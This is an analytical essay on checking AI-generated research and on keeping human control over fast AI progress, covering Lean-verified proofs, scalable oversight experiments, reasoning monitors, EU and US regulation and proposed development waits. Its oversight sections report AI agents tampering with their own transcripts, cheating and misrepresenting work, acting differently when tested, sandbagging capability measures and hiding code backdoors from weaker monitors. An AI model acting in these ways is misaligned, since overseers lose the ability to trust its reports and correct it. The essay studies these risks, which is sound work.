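When people can't read everything, they can sort the results and sample them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have let readers start with those. Reviewers could then check a random sample of 60 of the remaining results. If none had a serious error, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in twenty of all the remaining results did. This would help a university decide how far to trust those results as a group, but it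 wouldn't help a mathematician who needs one particular theorem.

To interpret a sample of results or a success rate, readers also need to know how many problems the model tried. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. Readers can check a proof without knowing about these failures, but they need to know about them to check a claim about how good the model is.

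Peer review was already under strain when GPT-4 was a leading model. One Useful Thing reported at the time that AI had written up to 17 percent of the text of reviews at a major AI conference. AI reviewers also seemed to prefer papers written by AI. But in one experiment, 82.4 percent of scientists found AI reviews more useful than at least some of their human ones. AI could therefore ease the shortage of reviewers, provided that its apparent preference for AI-written papers doesn't determine which papers are accepted.

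### Results that come too fast

Mathematicians can usually wait to check a theorem. A theorem about abelian varieties could go unchecked until next summer with little harm, unless other papers built on a mistake in it in the meantime. But a security flaw in new software can do damage on the day the software is released.

He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 software developers whose output doubled. Suppose a reviewer on such a team has ten hours a week and used to receive 20 code changes a week, which allowed half an hour for each. With 40 changes a week, the reviewer has 15 minutes for each. Still spending half an hour on each would leave 20 changes unreviewed every week, or 200 after ten weeks. The company could let an AI do some of the reviewing, but then someone has to check how well the AI reviews.

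Automated tests help, as does releasing a change to one percent of users before everyone gets it. People can then focus on reviewing the changes that could do the most harm or be hardest to undo, such as a change to how a hospital calculates doses, and spend little time on minor ones, such as the position of a button. This works only if somebody can quickly tell which changes need review, and some changes that look small have large effects.

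The problem is worse in AI research because each system helps to build the next. An error in one model may already have affected its successor by the time a reviewer reaches it. Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in the research will lose some of the expertise they need to find problems. Reviewers would then get worse at their job while their backlog grew, and hiring more wouldn't help much if nobody had learned the work by doing it.

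### Results too deep to understand

A proof can pass every mechanical test and still teach people very little. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed that the Navier–Stokes proof was correct, but struggled to learn anything from its 166 pages. "The paper is not written for humans," says Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He thought the paper could advance the field after serious rewriting. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster hoped that a deeper understanding of the equations would provide new tools for studying complicated flows, and eventually better models of turbulence. Knowing only that the equations can break down doesn't provide those tools.

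People can still use such a result without understanding it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his work, because he no longer had to get around several technical difficulties. But at the time nobody had verified the proof, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. If the proof is wrong, whatever he builds on it may be wrong too. With a Lean proof of the right statement, he could use the result safely even if nobody understood it.

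Machines can also help explain what they have proved. After a committee of physicists released Lean code for another OpenAI result, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, other groups began using AI agents within hours to turn the code into readable documents. But people can find an explanation satisfying and still learn nothing true from it. A better test is whether a mathematician who has read it can do something new, such as prove a related theorem or predict where the method will fail. If several people can, the explanation has probably given them some real understanding.

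### Claims without proofs

Most of science has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. If an AI claims that a drug lowers blood pressure, people have to test the claim by checking its predictions, repeating the studies and seeing how the drug works in practice, because logic alone can't establish it.

Checking an AI's predictions requires the least understanding of the research. Suppose an AI predicts whether each of 20 new compounds will dissolve in water, and a guess has an even chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing all 20 correctly is about one in a million. If the AI gets them all right, a chemist who can't follow its reasoning can still conclude that it can predict solubility better than chance. Its success would be little evidence that it can do the same for very different kinds of compounds, or that it can predict whether a compound is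 poisonous.

The AI must make its predictions before anybody sees the results. One Useful Thing warns that AI can tirelessly search a dataset until something looks significant. If it tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 50 will pass by chance. Publishing only those 50 would leave other researchers to sort through false findings that look statistically sound. Retesting them on fresh data should eliminate all but two or three.

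Replication, in which somebody else independently gets the same result, is hard when a company keeps its AI to itself. OpenAI said that nearly every one of its 722 manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts or release the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advised people to treat that claim as "unverified" until others could repeat the process. The claim about what the AI can do needs this kind of replication, but the proofs don't, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it.

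Using a product is the last test of the research behind it, and often the most convincing. A battery that lasts ten years in a car is a good battery, regardless of the theory behind it. But use exposes people to any dangers the earlier tests missed, and some harms take years to appear. This makes use the least suitable test for decisions that nobody can reverse.

### Misleading results

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, objected that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers. The mathematics was correct and finding the papers was useful, but the announcement described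 a literature search as a discovery. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have exposed the mistake, because the question was whether they were new.

The Yang–Mills result led to a similar argument a year later. OpenAI announced that its work included a proof that the theory exists, which is part of another million-dollar problem. The mathematician Peter Woit, a fierce critic, points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes certain further properties. He says OpenAI has produced that weak kind. Specialists can settle this by comparing the Lean statement with the official description, which is far less work than reading the 1,147-page proof.

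People wrote both of those announcements, but AI systems can also mislead. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. An investigator therefore needs records that the AI can't alter, and should trust those over the AI's summary of what it did.

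People can plant errors to estimate how many others a reviewer is missing. Suppose a company secretly adds 100 known flaws to a large program, and an AI reviewer finds 80 of them along with 40 real ones. If the real flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the program had around 50, and the reviewer missed about ten. The estimate would be much too low if the real flaws were subtler, as they might well be if another AI had hidden them on purpose.

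### Can weaker judges oversee stronger systems?

Finding a flaw is usually harder than recognising it once somebody has pointed it out. A reader of Mollick's essay on AI and research described using a chatbot to look over his review of a medical-device study. The chatbot pointed out that the researchers had told patients with the sponsor's device exactly how to use it, but had given no such instructions to those with the rival device. He had missed this, but could confirm it himself once he knew where to look.

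Scalable oversight tries to use this difference systematically. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or another AI. If one makes a false claim, the other has a reason to expose it. The judge then needs to settle only the disputed points and can ignore most of the underlying work.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 percent, and that of weaker AI judges from 48 to 76 percent. The debaters could quote passages from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found mixed results on tasks where the judge already had all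 the information and lacked only the skill to use it. Judging an advanced proof is more like those tasks, so the story results give less reason to expect that debate would help people check one.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it, and then fitted curves to the results. They measured ability with Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games for every one lost. They then used the curves to calculate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap, including when a chain of intermediate systems helps, each overseeing the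 next.

| Game | Calculated success at a 400-point gap (percent) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden villains | 13.5 |
| Finding a back door hidden in code | 10.0 |
| A war game | 9.4 |

A judge who tossed a coin in a two-sided debate would be right half the time, so 51.7 percent is also a poor result. The rates fall further for wider gaps. They come from simple games and extrapolated curves, so they shouldn't be taken as the odds of catching a real AI in a real laboratory. Still, an overseer who catches one hidden back door in ten is a weak safeguard, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reliable oversight by AI remained an unsolved problem.

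A new AI model should be easier to manage if it is only slightly stronger than one people already trust, because they have time to test it before they use it to oversee the next. This is a reason to worry about acceleration in AI research in particular, since it would widen the gap between successive models, leave less time to test each one, or both.

### AI that works on oversight

Oversight research could also speed up if AI did it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on automated alignment researchers, AI systems that work on getting AI to do what people intend. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working autonomously, found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. If this becomes routine, the tools for checking AI might improve as fast as the AI itself.

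People can measure progress on a problem with a clear score without following the research, as long as the AI hasn't found a way to raise the score dishonestly. Many alignment questions have no such score. Nobody can directly measure whether a model would behave well in a situation that has never come up, so an automated researcher might produce a persuasive but wrong answer. A badly aligned automated researcher might even sabotage the next model. People could test an automated researcher's methods on models with deliberately planted bad behaviour, though a method that finds planted faults may miss ones that arise naturally.

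People can also read what a model writes while it works. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search it for signs of cheating or other trouble. This gives people some warning of what a system is about to do, but only if the text reflects how the system reaches its decisions. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. If that trend continues, people will lose one of the few checks that don't depend on knowing the right answer.

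There is also too much text for people to read. OpenAI's agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone, which would take one person more than 3,000 years to read at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year. The monitors will therefore mostly be AI systems too, and people will read only the passages those systems flag.

### Has science ever needed full understanding?

People have long relied on results that nobody fully understands. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which a computer checked because no person could. Many mathematicians disliked it, but a proof assistant confirmed a later version of the proof in 2005. In medicine, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves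 pain, and they still argue about how lithium treats bipolar disorder.

These examples show that people can reasonably trust a result they don't understand. If we demanded full understanding of everything AI produces, we would be setting a standard that a good part of existing science fails. Nobody should turn down an effective cancer drug because a machine discovered it and people can't follow its explanation, since clinical trials would protect patients as they do now.

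The comparison is weaker in other respects. Appel and Haken understood their own strategy and left the tedious part to the computer, whereas the Riemann proof's human author says he is not yet an expert in some of its central ideas. The four-colour theorem was also unusual in getting decades of attention, which hundreds of results released together will not get. That lack of attention matters less for formal proofs, because Lean can check them mechanically.

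The comparison with drugs is weakest when people need to trust the AI itself. An AI system might behave differently if it can tell that somebody is testing it, which a lithium tablet can't do. A long record of good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence about an AI than about a drug.

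## How would human control differ under a partial and a full singularity?

Once people have checked a result, they still have to decide what to do about it. If the result could harm the public, they may have to pass a law, hire people to enforce it and take companies to court, and faster research doesn't by itself make parliaments faster.

### How long does a law take?

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The table lists when its main parts take effect, using dates from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The last column shows how many years of change at today's pace would fit into each wait if technology moved ten times faster.

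| Step | Date | Years since the proposal | Years of change at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bans | February 2025 | 3.8 | 38 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4.3 | 43 |
| Fines for developers of those models | August 2026 | 5.3 | 53 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | 6.6 | 66 |
| Rules for AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | 7.3 | 73 |

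After proposing its rules, the Commission had to wait 5.3 years before it could fine developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If change came ten times faster, that wait would contain about as much change as the years from 1973 to 2026. It would be like proposing rules before shops sold home computers and first being able to enforce them in the time of AI agents.

Even at the normal pace of AI progress, lawmakers had trouble keeping up. The original proposal for the EU's AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still negotiating, and the final law included such rules. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk uses and products because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities.

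Regulators also need staff to use their powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about seven for each of the five or so leading Western AI companies.

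In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call a tenfold acceleration "a century in a decade" and ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

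People would not think and talk ten times faster. If they did, none of this would matter, because the same history would just take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that a century of technological progress in less than a decade is likely. It estimates that AI research effort is on course to grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. Progress in medicine and other subjects with slow experiments would probably fall well short of that pace. But institutions would struggle even with much slower change. At three times today's pace, the Commission's 5.3-year wait would contain 16 years of change.

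Legislators can move faster if they agree on what they want. The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules took about eight months from proposal to law. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that this ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Most people could see the harm and knew roughly what to forbid. With a new kind of AI system, legislators would first have to find out what it can do.

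### When only a few fields speed up

Under a partial singularity, most institutions would still face familiar problems. Chan and colleagues suggest that society will have more time to respond if AI becomes superhuman in a few fields first. If only software sped up, for example, a government could move its best programmers into one new agency while hospitals and courts carried on as before.

People could also learn something from the first accidents if there were a long period in which AI was brilliant at programming but ordinary at most other things. Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that large jumps in ability from one model to the next would remove this opportunity, because society would never live with moderately powerful systems before it met very powerful ones.

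But a fast field can produce dangers that only slow fields can deal with. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to people one at a time.

Suppose AI could design a new virus or a vaccine against it in a day. If the virus first infected 100 people and the number doubled every week, it would reach about 100 million people in 20 weeks. The first COVID-19 vaccines took more than twice that long to get from design to authorization, and that was exceptionally fast. A better design tool would therefore help the attacker more than the defender, even if both had the same one.

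An attacker would also face some slow steps, such as making the virus. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI advice gave novices little measurable help with bench work. The difficulty of that work offers some protection, but less against a government or a skilled group that already has a laboratory.

Mathematics looks safer but still carries some risk. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. If an AI found a fast way to factor them, criminals could use the method as soon as they learned it, while banks might need years to replace all their systems.

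Attack and defence are more evenly matched in software, because AI can write the repair for a security flaw as fast as it can find the flaw. Chan and colleagues expect the two to keep pace in largely digital fields, though they note that human procedures could slow defenders down. For example, a hospital might receive a repair within an hour but have to wait until the weekend to restart its machines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, which shows that AI skill in one field can already harm people outside the research.

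A partial singularity therefore gives people more time only where defenders can work about as fast as attackers. The order in which fields speed up also matters. If AI gets good at designing viruses before companies learn to stop people misusing it, slow progress in other fields makes the problem worse, because vaccine production would be one of those slow fields.

### Progress that nobody outside can see

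AI research might also accelerate without the public noticing. A drug company has to recruit patients and apply for approval, but an AI company can write code, train a model and use it to help develop the next one, all inside its own data centres.

Field and colleagues asked researchers whether companies would release systems that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them internal and only four expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was that a release would help competitors. Ten researchers also mentioned scarce compute, since chips that are serving customers can't be used for the company's own research. One of them guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

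However, companies need revenue and investors, so they have good reason to sell their best systems, or at least to boast about them. Employees also leak secrets and change jobs. A company could still satisfy its investors with a weaker version and keep the strongest one for itself.

Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own announcements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* drew on internal data that the company had not previously published and could have kept private. It warned that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that companies have little obligation to share what they know about risks. They asked for protected ways to raise concerns, because ordinary whistleblower laws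 mostly cover illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

An outside group can learn more if a company gives it access. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved at certain tasks about twice as fast that year as before. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) says METR estimated that about 80 percent of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research. If so, the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that extra use. Several forecasters came to expect powerful AI sooner because of the report, although the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same about themselves.

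Those forecasters had reason to wait for METR, because a company that sells AI has a stake in how fast people think AI is improving. But METR could report on Anthropic only because Anthropic cooperated, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

A full singularity would be much harder to hide than a partial one. New drugs need patients, new factories need land and electricity, and millions of people would notice if robots began building their houses. But by then, the company that started it might already have a very large lead.

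### When every field speeds up at once

In a full singularity, governments couldn't concentrate on one or two fields. Suppose there are 20 fields, and every five years each produces something that needs a new law. A parliament then has to pass four laws a year. If two of the fields speed up tenfold, the number rises to 7.6, which a busy parliament might manage. If all 20 do, it rises to 40.

Many of those decisions would also be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect disputes over new weapons, who owns resources in space, and whether digital minds have rights. Each could take a generation to settle at the normal pace, but they might all arrive within a few years. Officials couldn't borrow experts from other ministries, because those would be just as busy.

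AI could help with some of this by drafting laws, comparing them with existing ones and explaining their likely effects to people who don't have time to read them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a great deal, but point out that people would still have to understand the advice and that many institutions have fixed schedules. A president would see forty years of change in a four-year term. Voters could let AI make more of the decisions, but their control would then depend on whether they could oversee the AI.

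They would also gradually lose the skills they need for that, just as reviewers might in AI research. Under a partial singularity, the loss would be limited to a few fields. A doctor would still know medicine well enough to notice if an AI gave a hospital strange advice. Under a full one, doctors, engineers and lawyers might all lose their expertise together, because beginners usually learn a profession by doing its routine work, and AI would do that work more cheaply.

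Skills would not necessarily fade. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still play extremely well, partly because they train with computers. But chess players compete with each other and enjoy the game. A hospital has less reason to pay trainees for years to do work that a machine does better, unless it wants people who can check the machine.

Institutions' slowness can itself be a form of control, because it can prevent a singularity in the subjects that depend on them. If a drug regulator insists on a three-year trial, medicine can't move faster than that trial, whatever AI discovers. A full singularity would therefore require regulators to decide faster or somebody to find a way around them. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that politics and regulation could greatly slow the use of AI, even if the technical conditions for an acceleration were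 met.

Regulation gives people more control over medicine than over AI research, where few companies need permission to run an experiment. But a regulator can't delay a treatment for long if patients can fly to a country that doesn't restrict it, and armies don't usually seek approval from civilian regulators.

### Checks on power

Courts, elections and rival armies limit how anyone can use power. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outperform everyone else. A state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a small military lead into a decisive one. If its rivals expected this, they might threaten or attack it first.

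Automation could also weaken the checks on a leader's power within a country. A leader who wants to ignore a court today needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and enough of them might refuse. If AI did their jobs, the leader would need far fewer people. Chan and colleagues suggest designing government AI to obey the law and giving courts, legislators and citizens AI tools to expose abuses.

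Power would stay more balanced if rivals could quickly copy each new advance. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available AI models are about four months behind the best private ones. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of today's progress. The gap would grow less if copying also sped up, but a company could make copying harder by keeping its best models internal.

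A partial singularity might be enough to upset the balance of power between states. A state with far better hackers than anyone else could read its rivals' plans and perhaps disable their weapons. But its rivals would still have their factories, their soldiers and their own scientists in every other field. A full singularity could give one group the lead in weapons, persuasion and industry together, leaving its opponents little to bargain with.

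### Laboratories and universities disagree

How seriously researchers take these dangers depends partly on where they work. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to this automation, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles.

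All the company researchers said that their colleagues regularly discussed self-improvement and that company leaders encouraged this. A PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another participant who had worked at a leading company said the difference arose because people inside had watched several years of confident objections turn out to be false.

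That may be right, but bias could also explain the difference. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. Academics have their own bias, because they earn respect by finding faults. We can't tell from the interviews which group is better informed. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than the rest.

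The researchers also disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI crossed them. According to one participant, the main difficulty is that a limit such as "no autonomous self-improvement" is too vague to enforce, while a precise one, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger. Almost all participants favoured more transparency, and several preferred it to fixed limits.

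### Should anyone slow the loop?

Chan and colleagues have three priorities for governments. The first is to find out how far companies have automated AI research. They suggest standard reports and independent auditors inside companies, much as American nuclear plants have resident inspectors. The second is to develop ways of steering and limiting an explosion, which include ways to pause particular AI research jobs at data centres. The third is to prepare society for the explosion's effects, with emergency plans and medical defences against engineered diseases.

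They also want governments to prepare these measures now and activate them when there is evidence that they are needed. This is a sensible answer to slow lawmaking. A parliament can spend five years agreeing on what should happen when AI passes some threshold, and officials can then act on the day it does. But it is hard to choose the right threshold five years ahead.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has gone further and called for a slower pace. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he proposed three steps in September 2026. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, AI companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards, and governments would seek an agreement with China that accounts for the possibility of secret cheating.

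On 30 November Amodei added a waiting period. Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for the first 14 days, except on safety. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes his post, reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

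The wait directly affects what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once. With a 90-day wait, at most four generations a year could each help build the next. If each generation doubled efficiency, the gain over a year would be 16-fold. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations, for a gain of about 67 million-fold. Real training runs take too long to fit 26 generations into a year, so the shorter wait has little effect unless training becomes much faster.

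But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last, and older models could keep doing research while the new one sat idle. Ord also mentions limiting how much capability may rise in a month. That would deal with large jumps, but it needs a good measure of capability, and a company could train its model to score badly on that measure.

A company that delays loses ground to its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese ones is rarely more than six to 12 months. If a 90-day wait set a company back by the full 90 days with each generation, two generations would use up a six-month lead. This is a good reason for a law that applies to every company, and a stronger one for an agreement with China. Anthropic had already asked AI companies in June to prepare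 for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

Critics also worry about who would control the power to slow AI development. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about doing the same for the regulator, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies. Chan and colleagues take seriously the similar risk that a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

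Others think Amodei asks for too little. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted in November that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Anyone who shares that forecast would see little benefit in a 90-day wait.

The US administration opposes strict limits on AI. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one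 of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

Zuckerberg's example and Anthropic's six-week delay show that companies sometimes stop without a law requiring it. But in both cases the company decided when to stop and for how long, and a competitor could have used the time to catch up.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to doubt that anyone needs to slow AI down. They argue that even very capable AI would take decades to change society, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They prefer policies that help society withstand accidents and misuse to policies that restrict who may build AI.

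This argument is strong for hospitals and power stations, and the history of electricity supports it. It is weaker for AI research, where the company that builds a system can start using it immediately. It is also weaker for attackers, who don't need a cautious organisation to adopt their methods. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a full singularity is unlikely to surprise governments, but a partial one still could.

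The proposals therefore suit the two cases differently:

| Measure | In a partial singularity | In a full singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and auditors inside AI companies | The main way for outsiders to notice it | Most useful before it begins |
| A wait before new models do AI research | Slows the loop directly | Does little about robots and laboratories already at work |
| Vaccine factories and other slow defences | Needed where attack is faster than defence | Needed against many more dangers at once |
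| AI tools for regulators, courts and parliaments | Needed in a few agencies | Needed almost everywhere |
| Agreements between states | Could concentrate on data centres | Would also have to cover weapons and industry |

Reporting compares well with the other measures because it is relatively undemanding and would be useful even if no singularity came. It would also help governments tell which case they were in. A wait is harder to justify on present evidence, but it might be the only measure in the table that could stop a partial singularity from becoming a full one.

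### The law in December 2026

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules, including those in California, New York and the EU, either don't properly cover the AI that companies use internally or don't specify what companies must measure. The law is therefore weakest on AI used inside companies, which is where a partial singularity would probably begin.

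The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in the summer, could change this. It would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

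Other members of Congress want to go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until the government sets up a new safety agency. The bill defines superintelligence by several criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research. Companies say their models already have that ability. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Democrats won both houses in November, but a Republican president can veto the bills they pass.

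Congress also has to decide what happens to state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state rules on audits and incident reports, while Trahan's version would allow stricter ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Technology companies want a single national standard because 50 different ones are expensive to follow. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposes a proposal to block state laws for three years, which he considers a very long time in AI.

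The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In a partial singularity, that limit would quickly become outdated. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year, a developer can match today's 10²⁶-operation model next year with a third of the computing. If progress were ten times faster, efficiency would rise about 59,000-fold in a year. The largest companies would still be covered, because they would use all the chips they have, but a small company could build an equally capable model far below the limit. Chan and colleagues suggest applying the strictest rules to companies whose systems are good enough at AI research. Such a rule would stay useful longer, but officials would have to test the systems to know which companies it covers.
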